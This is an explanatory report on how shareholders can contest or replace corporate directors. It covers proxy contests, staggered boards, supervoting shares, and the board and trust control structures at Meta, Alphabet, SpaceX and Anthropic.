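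So the shares alone could not have justified the campaign. But Engine No. 1 was a new firm, and beating one of the world's largest oil companies would build its reputation with investors. A few weeks after the vote, it launched an index fund with the ticker symbol VOTE. The simple calculation leaves out such benefits, which go only to the challenger and so avoid the free-rider problem.

ExxonMobil was also vulnerable because it had lost $22 billion in 2020 and its shares had lagged behind its competitors' for years. Engine No. 1 proposed four candidates, most with long experience in energy, and argued that the company had invested badly and had no credible plan for a fall in oil demand. Large public pension funds supported the campaign. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, together held about a fifth of the shares, and each voted for some of Engine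 No. 1's candidates. In May 2021, three of the four candidates won seats on the 12-member board.

The size of a challenger's own stake affects whether a contest is worth starting much more than whether the challenger can win it. Engine No. 1 could win because other investors held nearly all the votes and none of them controlled the company alone. The same campaign would have failed against a founder whose supervoting shares carried a majority of the votes.

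### The universal proxy card

Before September 2022, each side in a contest sent its own proxy card, and a shareholder who did not attend the meeting had to choose one. Someone who wanted one of the challenger's candidates and most of the board's usually could not vote for exactly that combination.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, then introduced the universal proxy card. Each side's card now has to list all the candidates, so shareholders can choose candidates from both sides. The challenger has to give the company its candidates' names at least 60 days before the anniversary of the last annual meeting. It also has to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power, so it cannot put a name on the ballot without campaigning.

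This makes individual directors easier to target, because a challenger can ask shareholders to replace only the weakest. At the oil refiner Phillips 66 in 2025, shareholders filled four seats with two candidates from the hedge fund Elliott and two from the company.

Contests remain expensive under the universal proxy card. Booth reports that the card turned each seat into a separate referendum, which gave both sides more to argue about and spend money on. Elliott's campaign at Phillips 66 cost roughly $33 million and included a podcast and a YouTube series. Elliott could afford this more easily than Engine No. 1 because it held more than $2.5 billion of Phillips 66 shares, and a rise of about 1.3% in their price would have covered the cost.

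Boards can also make nominating harder. Many have bylaws that require challengers to disclose their backers and plans in great detail and let the board reject a nomination if anything is missing. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to enforce such bylaws at the drug company AIM ImmunoTech because its board had adopted them to obstruct a challenge. But a challenger who relies on this ruling has to pay for a lawsuit as well as a campaign.

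### What a contest does to directors and companies

Directors have reason to fear contests even if they expect to win. Fos (2013) reports in *Career Consequences of Proxy Contests* that more than 80% of the directors at targeted companies had left the board four years later. Their seats on other companies' boards fell by more than 30% over five years. The contests may not have caused these losses, since challengers tend to target badly run companies, whose directors might have lost seats anyway.

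Fos and Tsoutsoura (2014) separated the two explanations in *Shareholder democracy in play*, using all the proxy contests from 1996 to 2010. On a staggered board, only some directors are up for election in the year a challenger arrives, and the company set that schedule long before. All the directors share the same company and the same poor results, but shareholders can vote out only those up for election. Those directors lost 58% more seats on other boards than their colleagues did.

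The comparison probably understates how much a contest harms directors, because those who did not have to stand may also have suffered from bad publicity. In an earlier version of the work, defeated directors could expect to lose 0.81 seats on other boards, compared with 0.36 for those who stood and kept their seats.

Shareholders tend to welcome contests. In *The Disciplinary Effects of Proxy Contests*, Fos (2017) examined all proxy contests from 1994 to 2012 and found that the target's shares gained an average of 6.5% more around the announcement than market movements would explain. The gains were largest when the challenger wanted to change the business strategy or thought the company was undervalued. Contests over governance or capital structure did not raise the company's value.

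Fos also compared future targets with similar companies. The targets were smaller, and cheaper relative to their assets. Their shares were easier to trade, and institutions and activist investors owned more of them. Before a contest, the targets cut investment, built up cash, paid more to shareholders and strengthened their managers' defences. Fos interprets these changes as attempts to influence the likelihood of a challenge.

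If that is right, the threat of a contest affects incumbents who have not yet faced one, as Baumol's theory predicts, but a board can respond by making itself harder to remove instead of doing a better job.

Boards often settle before a vote, especially when the challenger looks likely to win. According to Booth, a settled contest cost the challenger about $700,000 on average in 2025, far less than winning a vote.

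### Staggered boards

A staggered board forces a challenger to win two elections, and shareholders may hesitate to support the challenger in the first because a win would leave them with a divided board for a year. In a 2003 draft, Bebchuk and Cohen cite evidence that no hostile bidder since at least 1996 had persisted long enough to win both. They also report that an effective staggered board more than doubled a target's chance of still being independent a year after a hostile bid, from 31% to 64%.

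Not every staggered board is effective in this sense. If the staggered terms are set in the bylaws, shareholders can usually repeal them, but they cannot amend the charter unless the board proposes the change. Shareholders may also be able to dismiss directors mid-term, or to add board seats and fill them.

Whether staggered boards are bad for shareholders is much more disputed. Bebchuk and Cohen (2005), in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, found that companies with staggered boards had lower values relative to their assets. Their sample covered the S&P 500 and other significant American companies from 1995 to 2002, according to an NBER summary of the same name (2005). In the paper's 2003 draft, the median reduction was about 6% of market value. The effect appeared only when the staggered board was set up in the charter, not in the bylaws. Bylaws give a board the same continuity but less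 protection from removal, which suggests that this protection accounted for the effect.

Bebchuk and Cohen also looked at companies that already had a staggered board in 1990. These companies had lower values in 1995–2002 even after allowing for their value in 1990, which makes it less likely that companies adopted staggered boards because they were already doing badly.

Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, tracked companies that changed their board structure and found no evidence that staggered boards lowered firm value. Staggered boards were associated with higher value at companies that relied on innovation or on close relationships with employees, customers or suppliers. They argue that a board safe from sudden removal can commit to long projects, which makes others more willing to invest in working with the company.

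Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon repeated both kinds of study on up to 2,961 companies from 1991 to 2013 (*Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). They reproduced both effects, but the negative one disappeared when they accounted for the companies' other defences, and the positive one disappeared when they split the period in two. They concluded that a staggered board has no significant effect on value in general, though it may help some companies and hurt others. In *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value* (2017), Cohen and Wang defended separate evidence, from share price movements around Delaware court rulings, that investors see staggered boards as harmful.

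A company's age may explain some of the disagreement. Guernsey, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Thirty Years of Change*, used machine learning and manual checks to identify staggered boards at nearly all listed American companies from 1991 to 2020. In the 1990s and 2000s, staggered boards raised the value of newly listed companies and lowered the value of older ones. This pattern disappeared in the 2010s, when companies became more likely to drop their staggered boards as they matured.

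Guernsey and colleagues also found that the decline of staggered boards is confined to larger companies. In the S&P 500, the share of companies with a staggered board fell from 60% in the early 1990s to 12% in 2020. Outside the S&P 1500, it rose from 42% to 52%. Among the youngest companies in the 2010s, it was 73%. Anthropic's plan for a staggered board is therefore normal for a newly listed company, though not for one of its size.

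### When nobody opposes the director

*Electing Directors* (Cai, Garner and Walkling, 2009) analysed 13,384 unopposed elections at 2,488 shareholder meetings between 2003 and 2005. Directors normally received more than 90% of the vote, even at poorly performing companies. Those who missed more than a quarter of board meetings received 14% fewer votes. Directors received 19% fewer votes when Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser that advises investors how to vote, gave them a negative recommendation.

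Low votes made little difference to whether directors were elected, and Cai and colleagues found no damage to the directors' reputations. They did find that lower votes for pay committee members affected how far the chief executive's later pay departed from the normal level, and that lower votes for independent directors affected whether the chief executive left.

With a larger sample and more years, Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala (2019), in *The power of shareholder votes*, found that withheld votes do hurt directors. According to Aliuddin's (2020) summary of the same title, they followed 83,496 unopposed elections from 2003 to 2014 for up to a year each. To separate anger at a director from anger at the company, they subtracted the average withheld vote for the whole board from each director's own. Directors with more withheld votes were more likely to leave. Chairs and other leading directors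 attracted more opposition but were less likely to leave, and tended to lose their leadership roles or committee seats instead.

Heath, Huang and Shu (2025), in *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal*, found that opposition from active mutual funds, which choose their shares, was more strongly linked to a director's later departure than opposition from passive funds, which have to hold whatever is in their index. They studied votes in unopposed elections from 2007 to 2020. A director was 2.6 percentage points less likely to be on the board three years later if an active fund had opposed them, and 1.1 points less likely if a passive fund had. The difference remained even between active and passive funds run by the same firm.

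Heath and colleagues attribute this difference to the threat of selling. The difference was larger where executives' pay depended more on the share price and where a fund could sell its shares easily, but it did not vary with how well informed the funds were. Boards responded less to both kinds of fund at companies with stronger defences, and the difference disappeared at the best-defended companies.

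These effects on any one director's chances are small. Withholding votes works better as a complaint than as a means of removal. *Understanding Uncontested Director Elections* similarly finds that high withheld votes rarely lead a director to leave but often lead the company to deal with the specific problem. Booth reports that more activists ran campaigns to withhold votes in 2025 because they could avoid the expense of nominating anyone.

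### Changes to American rules in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, several changes in the United States have made it harder for shareholders to pressure boards, although none removes the right to nominate a rival director.

Shareholder proposals are resolutions, usually non-binding, that a shareholder can have the company put to a vote at the company's expense. Shareholders cannot use them to nominate directors, but they are a cheap way to show a board that its shareholders are unhappy, and campaigners against staggered boards relied on them heavily. In February 2025 the SEC's staff made it easier for companies to exclude proposals. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for exclusions through September 2026, so a shareholder who disagreed with one would have to go to court. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets listed companies based there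 accept proposals only from holders of at least $1 million worth or 3% of the shares.

Other SEC guidance from February 2025 affects the large index fund managers. An investor with more than 5% of a company can file a short disclosure form if it does not seek to influence control. Under the guidance, an investor that makes its support for directors conditional on a change in policy may lose that right. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they worked out what they could say. They can still vote for a challenger, as they did at ExxonMobil, but they have more reason to be careful about warning a board beforehand that they might.

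Proxy advisers are also under pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on them and asked the competition authorities to investigate them. Glass Lewis, the main rival of ISS, had already said it would stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations from 2027, and in January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using outside advisers for its votes at American companies. A challenger who could once win over many funds by convincing two advisory firms may have to convince more funds one by one. This would raise the cost of a campaign, but it could also help a challenger whom the advisers would have opposed.

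## Can shareholders unseat directors at the listed developers?

Engine No. 1 could win seats at ExxonMobil because nobody there controlled the vote. Nobody controls it at Microsoft or Amazon either, where each share has one vote. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders hold supervoting shares, and no challenger can win a vote that the founders oppose.

None of the five has a proxy contest for board seats on record, but a challenger's prospects would differ greatly between them.

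| Company | Founders' share of votes | Founders' share of capital | Smallest group able to replace a majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | About 1% | About 1% | Probably dozens of institutions |
| Amazon | Under 10% | Under 10% | Probably dozens of institutions |
| Alphabet | 52.7% | At least 6% | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together |
| Meta | 61% | 14% | Mark Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | About 85% before listing | Probably over 40% | Elon Musk |

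### Microsoft and Amazon

Shareholders at Microsoft and Amazon elect the whole board every year, and any shareholder who gives notice in time can nominate a rival. Both companies also offer proxy access, which lets a group of up to 20 shareholders put candidates for up to about a fifth of the seats on the company's own ballot. The group must have held at least 3% of the shares for three years. At a company worth $2 trillion, 3% is $60 billion, so only very large investors can use this route.

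An ordinary proxy contest needs far less money. Suppose a fund holds $2 billion of shares, has a 40% chance of winning, and expects to spend $33 million, as Elliott did at Phillips 66. To break even, it needs a win to raise the share price by:

33 ÷ (0.4 × 2,000) = 4.1%

The fund would own only 0.1% of a $2 trillion company, so it would depend on other shareholders for nearly all the votes it needed. But anyone who can persuade the large institutions can win those votes.

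Pressure from an activist shareholder has won a seat on Microsoft's board without any seat being contested in an election. In 2013 the fund ValueAct held about 0.8% of the company, worth roughly $2 billion. A week after chief executive Steve Ballmer announced his retirement, Microsoft agreed to offer a board seat to ValueAct's president, Mason Morfit, and ValueAct agreed in return not to campaign against the board. Morfit joined the board in 2014.

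Investors at Amazon have instead withheld votes from directors. In 2022, New York City's pension officials urged shareholders to vote against two directors over the company's treatment of its workers, but shareholders re-elected both.

Directors can serve for many years at both Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft aims to keep the average tenure of its independent directors at ten years or less, while Patricia Stonesifer had been on Amazon's board for 28 years when shareholders re-elected her in 2025. A challenger could have stood against her at each election, so her tenure is better evidence of shareholders' consent than the same record would be at Meta.

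### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. Larry Page holds 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The Class B shares that give them these votes make up about 6% of Alphabet's capital, and the founders also own non-voting shares.

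Neither Page nor Brin alone has a majority of Alphabet's votes. If they opposed each other, Page could win with the support of other shareholders holding about 23% of the votes, and Brin with about 25%. A challenge to Alphabet's board could therefore succeed with one founder's support. At Meta, Zuckerberg can defeat any challenge to the board. He has 61% of the company's votes and 14% of its capital, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*.

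The two boards differ greatly on other measures. In June 2026 Alphabet's shareholders re-elected the same ten directors as in 2025, who had served for an average of 17 years. At most two of them joined after Sundar Pichai became chief executive in December 2019, so the board's co-opted share is at most 0.2. At Meta, five of the twelve directors have joined since the start of 2024. All except Zuckerberg joined after he became chief executive, so the co-opted share is 11/12, or 0.92. As in the Dunmore example, Alphabet's low figure reflects a change of chief executive rather than weaker founder control.

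Meta's board turnover also happened without contests. Dina Powell McCormick joined the board in April 2025 and resigned in December, according to Meta's *Form 8-K Current Report* (2025). She became the company's president the following month.

### Removing the founder from the vote count

A controlling holder's votes can hide how other shareholders feel about a director. Suppose the controlling holder casts a fraction c of the votes, all in favour, and the director's total support is S. The other shareholders cast 1 − c of the votes, and S − c of the votes in favour came from them. Support among the others is therefore:

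(S − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If S is 90% and c is 60%, the others cast 40% of the votes, and 75% of those were in favour.

John Elkann, who runs the Agnelli family's holding company Exor, received the lowest support of the twelve candidates at Meta's meeting on 27 May 2026. Meta's *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026), filed two days later, lists 4.11 billion votes for Elkann and 0.86 billion withheld, which is 82.7% support. The Class B shares at the meeting, nearly all of them Zuckerberg's, carried 3.42 billion votes, or 68.9% of the votes cast on directors. If all of these went to Elkann, his support among the other shareholders was:

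(82.7 − 68.9) ÷ (100 − 68.9) = 44%

Most of the remaining votes therefore went against Elkann, who kept his seat.

In the formula, c must be a share of the votes cast. Zuckerberg's share of those is higher than his 61% of all votes because many other shareholders don't vote. Using 61% would put Elkann's support among the other shareholders at 56%, wrongly suggesting that he won a majority of their votes.

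| Director | Company | Votes for (billions) | Total support | Estimated support without Class B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John Elkann | Meta | 4.11 | 82.7% | 44% |
| Peggy Alford | Meta | 4.29 | 86.4% | 56% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 4.65 | 93.6% | 79% |
| Charles Songhurst | Meta | 4.92 | 99.1% | 97% |
| John Hennessy | Alphabet | 10.52 | 85.0% | 54% |
| Frances Arnold | Alphabet | 11.13 | 89.9% | 69% |
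| Larry Page | Alphabet | 12.11 | 97.9% | 93% |
| Martin Chávez | Alphabet | 12.24 | 98.9% | 97% |

Attendance may explain part of the opposition to Elkann. He and Dana White, head of the fighting promotion company UFC, both missed more than a quarter of their meetings in 2025, according to a company statement quoted in corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Cai and colleagues found that directors who miss this many meetings usually get fewer votes. But White's estimated support excluding Class B shares was 72%, so other shareholders probably had further objections to Elkann.

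At Alphabet, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign. Meta's ballot offers only "for" and "withheld", which gives shareholders no way to vote against a director, so John Elkann would have won even if Mark Zuckerberg had abstained.

Shareholders at both companies also voted on proposals to give every share one vote. The controlling holders oppose these proposals, so all the support comes from other shareholders, and the formula for support among them becomes S ÷ (1 − c). At Meta, 26.5% of the votes were in favour and Class B shares accounted for 69.0% of the votes cast, which implies that about 85% of the other votes were in favour. At Alphabet, 31.1% of the votes were in favour, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates 96% support without Class B.

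However, Page and Brin do not own all of Alphabet's Class B shares. Removing only their votes gives 79% support for equal voting and raises Hennessy's support from 54% to 62%. These estimates also depend on the founders having voted every share with the board. If they didn't, the other shareholders supported the directors more, and equal voting less, than estimated.

A proposal for Meta to publish vote results for each share class failed, so the vote without Class B shares still has to be estimated. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged shareholders to support the proposal, which got 20% of the vote, or about 65% without Class B.

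### SpaceX

Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger than Zuckerberg's at Meta. SpaceX's Class B shares have ten votes each, and their holders alone elect a majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* puts Musk's holding before the listing at about 94% of the Class B shares and 85% of all votes. If the other shares had one vote each, he must have owned more than 40% of the capital.

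Zuckerberg would lose his voting majority at Meta if he sold enough voting shares, or if the company issued enough to others. Musk keeps control of a majority of SpaceX's board seats as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, however many Class A shares the company issues.

Musk is also protected as an executive, because only Class B holders can remove him as SpaceX's chief executive or chair, according to *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026). At most companies with a controlling founder, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the founder then has to replace the board to reverse the decision. Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that SpaceX's provision was "not common".

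As a controlled company, SpaceX doesn't need a majority of independent directors. Meta has the same exemption but has kept an independent majority (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026, *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*). SpaceX listed in June 2026, after most American companies had held their annual meetings, so there are no comparable vote totals for its directors.

Shareholders will also find it hard to take SpaceX's directors to court. Mint reports that the company is using a Texas law to stop shareholders from suing unless they together own at least 3% of its shares, and that it requires arbitration instead of class actions. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX sought, 3% would be worth $52.5 billion. When Musk's car company, Tesla, was under Delaware law, a shareholder with nine shares sued over his 2018 pay package and won, though the state's Supreme Court later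 reinstated the package.

SpaceX's shareholders other than Musk cannot remove him. Tesla has a single class of shares, and Mint reports that in July 2025 Musk told its investors he wanted more control there, but that they should still be able to remove him if he went "crazy".

SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026. A parent company chooses the directors of a business it owns outright, so xAI no longer has a board that outside shareholders can contest. Anyone who wanted to change how xAI is run would have to win a board contest at SpaceX. Musk chairs SpaceX's nine-member board, according to Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* (2026).

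### What unequal voting does to companies

Page and Brin defended supervoting shares in a letter to investors before Google's 2004 listing. They argued that the shares would let the company pursue long-term projects despite pressure for quick profits, but the same protection also lets a founder persist with bad projects.

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick studied companies with two share classes in *Extreme Governance* (2010). These companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the capital, and less when insiders held more of the votes. This pattern might have arisen because founders of certain kinds of company are more likely to choose supervoting shares. To check, they predicted which companies would have such shares from characteristics when they listed, such as whether the company was named after a person. The estimated effects stayed about the same size but became less certain.

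Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, found that companies with a wider gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the capital paid chief executives more and made more acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Investors also valued these companies' cash and capital spending less.

Supervoting shares may protect chief executives too. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter's *What's in a Vote?* (2008) found that among newly listed companies, poor performance made a change of chief executive more likely at those with one class of shares, but not at those with two.

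Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) that a controlling holder's incentives get worse as their share of the capital shrinks. A founder with 14% of the capital bears $14 million of a $100 million loss, so would gain from a decision that caused the loss if it brought the founder more than $14 million in private benefits. With 7% of the capital, more than $7 million would be enough.

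Ten-vote shares limit how far this can go. Let x be the share of the company's capital that the founder holds in ten-vote shares, and n the share of the capital that carries no votes. If everyone else's voting shares have one vote each, the founder has a majority when:

10x > 1 − n − x, which gives x > (1 − n) ÷ 11

Without non-voting shares, the founder needs just over 9.1% of the capital to keep control. At Alphabet, 45% of shares are non-voting, which lowers the minimum to 5%. Anthropic has no such minimum, because its founders' control comes from a class of common stock without economic value. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this class and four others.

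Some evidence also supports Page and Brin's argument. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that companies with two share classes were worth more than comparable single-class companies when they listed, but the advantage tended to fade as they aged. Supervoting shares might therefore protect useful long-term projects at a young company but mostly protect incumbents at an old one. That would be a reason to give such shares an expiry date, which neither Alphabet's nor Meta's have.

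Meta's history is ambiguous. Its shares lost nearly two thirds of their value in 2022 while Zuckerberg spent heavily on virtual reality, and without a controlling shareholder, the board might well have faced a challenge. The shares later more than recovered, although the virtual reality business kept losing billions of dollars a year.

The research is also only a rough guide to companies like Meta. In Gompers and colleagues' sample, insiders typically had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the capital, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 47 for Zuckerberg.

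Stock exchanges can limit supervoting shares without banning them. Hong Kong's current rules require companies with such shares to give every share one vote when shareholders elect or remove independent directors. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer with supervoting shares, listed there in January 2026. Baidu, which listed in New York in 2005 under looser rules, has ten-vote shares that give its founder Robin Li most of the votes. Alibaba's shares have one vote each, but a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of the directors. If shareholders reject one of its candidates, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting.

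### The lawsuit over Meta's new shares

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder may still be able to sue. In October 2026, Meta shareholders went to court in Delaware over a plan that would let Mark Zuckerberg sell up to half of his stake in the company without losing any votes.

Meta's board approved the plan on 19 October, on the advice of a special committee of directors it considered independent. The next day, Zuckerberg's holding companies approved it in writing with 56.1% of the votes. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) told the other shareholders that there would be no meeting and that they did not need to act. Delaware law generally also lets a majority holder remove directors in writing, without giving a reason, unless the board is staggered. Zuckerberg could therefore have removed the directors who negotiated with him.

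Under the plan, each shareholder would receive one non-voting Class C share for every share they already held. Meta's *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026), filed in October, sets out the restrictions on Zuckerberg. He could freely sell 20% of his new shares. To sell one of the others, he would generally have to sell a voting share as well, or convert a ten-vote share into a one-vote share. But each quarter he stayed on full-time as an executive or executive chair would free another 2.5% of his new shares from this condition. After 32 such quarters, or eight years, he could sell all of them without giving up any votes.

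If he did, his share of the capital would fall from 14% to about 7%, but he would keep 61% of the votes. Because half of Meta's shares would then carry no votes, the minimum share of capital needed for control would also fall, from 9.1% to about 4.5%. Any further sale of Class C shares by the company would lower that minimum again.

Meta's board argued that non-voting shares would help the company raise money, pay employees and make acquisitions without diluting existing votes. The company planned to sell $60 billion of shares to help pay for its AI investments, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* (2026). According to dpa-AFX's *Meta legt neue Aktienstruktur auf Eis* (2026), Zuckerberg also had a personal reason, because California was considering a one-off 5% tax on billionaires' wealth and he would have had to sell shares to pay it. He threatened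 to leave the state to get the share plan through. Voters rejected the tax in early November.

Union pension funds and other shareholders sued Zuckerberg and Meta's directors in late October (Rutz, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*, 2026). The court combined ten lawsuits into one case, whose lead plaintiffs include the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS and the Danish pension company PFA. They allege that the directors gave in to pressure from Zuckerberg and breached their duties to the other shareholders. They also object that Meta obtained neither an outside opinion on whether the terms were fair nor the approval of independent shareholders, according to a German investment site's account of the complaint (*Meta-Aktie*, 2026).

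The committee's independence is especially important because Delaware changed its law in March 2025. For most deals with a controlling holder, a company can now protect itself from such claims with either a properly informed committee of disinterested directors or a vote of disinterested shareholders. Previously, it needed both for the strongest protection. If the court finds that the committee was disinterested and did its job properly, the lack of a shareholder vote may not matter.

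The plaintiffs have already won a delay. On 4 November the court agreed to hold a hearing in early January on whether to block the plan temporarily (Rutz, 2026, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). Two weeks later, Meta promised not to issue the new shares before or during the trial, which will run from 19 to 23 April 2027. Its charter change could still take effect on 19 January (Fakti, 2026, *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*).

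A similar lawsuit succeeded without a judgment. When Meta, then called Facebook, proposed non-voting shares in April 2016, a shareholder sued within two days (Reuters, 2016). Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify (Mint, *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*).

Facebook, not its directors, then paid the plaintiffs' lawyers more than $68 million, on top of over $20 million for its own defence. Another shareholder sued to recover the money for Facebook, but the Delaware courts dismissed the case because the shareholder had not first asked the board to act, according to Justia's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*. A lawsuit is easier to start than a proxy contest because lawyers can take on the cost in the hope that the company will pay them if they win.

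In the current case, the court could block the new shares or order compensation, but Zuckerberg would still have 61% of the votes, enough to elect the directors he supports at the next annual meeting.

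## Who can replace the people who govern Anthropic?

At Meta or SpaceX, one founder can decide who sits on the board. Anthropic splits that power between two small groups. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect and remove four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders control the vote for the other three. Public shareholders have no vote on the trust's four seats, and the founders can outvote them on the rest.

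### The seven board seats

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which has no economic value and generally carries a vote only on the directors the trust elects. The founders, through a company called Founder LLC, hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote for the other three seats. The Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry the remaining 49.9%.

A challenger who won every Class A vote would therefore still lose by 50.1% to 49.9% if Founder LLC opposed them. The real margin would be wider, because many shareholders don't vote. According to Libnanews, the charter sets the weight of the Class F share as a proportion of the votes available on a chosen date. If Class A holders then cast only 70% of their votes, Founder LLC's share of the votes cast would be:

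50.1 ÷ (50.1 + 0.7 × 49.9) = 59%

The founders also own Class A shares. Based on the individual holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they had about 1.70 billion shares in total at the end of September 2026, including some options. They sold 23.65 million in the listing, which left them with about 12.7% of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding, a total given in Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. If all the outstanding shares were Class A, the founders' own holdings would add about six points to their 50.1%. The true figure is higher because some of the outstanding shares are non-voting Class N shares held by partners such as Amazon and Google. But Libnanews notes that the founders need not vote their own shares the way Founder LLC votes.

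A challenger must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. At Anthropic, all the Class A shares together carry less than that, so a challenger would have to ask the founders for their votes too.

Investors had a more secure board seat before the listing. In early October, loops found that holders of voting preferred stock, the class private investors usually buy, elected one director on their own, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. All three seats are now subject to the general vote, which the founders control.

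If the trust's five trustees decide by simple majority, three of them could replace every director in the trust's four seats. Mowshowitz describes one of those seats as "trickier" than the others, so the trust's majority on the board may be less secure than it looks from the seat count.

A board majority can dismiss the chief executive, so in principle three trustees could bring about Dario Amodei's dismissal by electing directors who favoured it. They could not have done so in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, because the trust could then elect only one of Anthropic's five directors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance post from that autumn describes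 a plan for the trust to elect two directors and then three.

### How the founders cast their vote

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and any four of them can decide, though some decisions need a larger majority. Protos points out that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

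If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. Suppose one founder abstains on a challenger's candidacy and the others split three to three, while Class A holders favour the challenger by 60% to 40%. The Class F votes would also divide 60–40, and the challenger would win. Public shareholders could therefore choose a director only if the founders failed to reach a majority, and they would need a candidate on the ballot before they knew that the founders disagreed.

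Four of the seven founders together hold about 7% of the company's capital, and they could keep control with much less. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven gave away that much, they would together own about 0.25% of the company and still control every general vote.

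### Founder control was a late addition

Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June 2026. That draft had no founder share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares the seven versions Anthropic later released. The trust would have elected a majority of the board, and no founder would have had special votes. A later draft added the Class F share.

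The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* made the plan public in August and describes it as the first time Anthropic's leaders would have extra votes. In September the company was asking shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The public prospectus followed on 26 October.

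Under the first draft, investors who bought shares in the listing could have run a proxy contest for the three board seats outside the trust's control. They could not have won a majority, but they might have placed a critic on the board. The Class F share made the board less contestable by removing this option before public shareholders could use it.

Adding the share before the listing also lowered the legal risk. At the internet company Cloudflare, the founders tried to secure their control seven years after it went public, and shareholders sued them in Delaware. Anthropic has told investors about its founders' control before they buy shares. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder for shareholders to vote out directors, and described it as having no direct precedent among public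 companies.

### When the founders' control ends

The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. It starts to lapse if Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews, citing the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. The founders' control would therefore last about 18 months after the fifth of the seven founders left. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end their control.

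Control would become more concentrated as founders left. Each continuing founder has one vote, so four founders can direct the 50.1% voting share while six or seven remain, and three can while four or five remain. If only three remained, two could direct it.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will then become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. As long as the founders can outvote everyone else, a hostile bidder gains nothing by buying Class A shares. Once they no longer can, a bidder could buy enough of those shares to win elections, but the staggered board would slow it down.

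The effect of the staggered board depends on whether the trust still has its share of the seats. If it does, a challenger can win at most three of the seven, however long the campaign lasts. If it doesn't, shareholders will elect all seven directors, but in staggered groups of three, two and two, so a challenger would need to win at two annual meetings to gain a four-seat majority.

Anthropic will probably be an older company by the time its board becomes staggered. Guernsey and colleagues found that staggered boards once lowered the value of older companies.

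### How trustees get and lose their seats

Anthropic created the Class T stock when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. The company chose the first five trustees, and since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones in consultation with the company. Terms last one year. If the trustees have followed that rule, his colleagues have renewed the term of Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair and the only original trustee still serving, three times.

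Because terms are short, the trustees can easily remove a colleague by declining to renew that person's term. Nobody outside the trust has a published right to do the same. Who, if anyone, can dismiss a trustee mid-term is unknown, because the trust agreement is private and, as loops notes, the trust does not have to make public filings.

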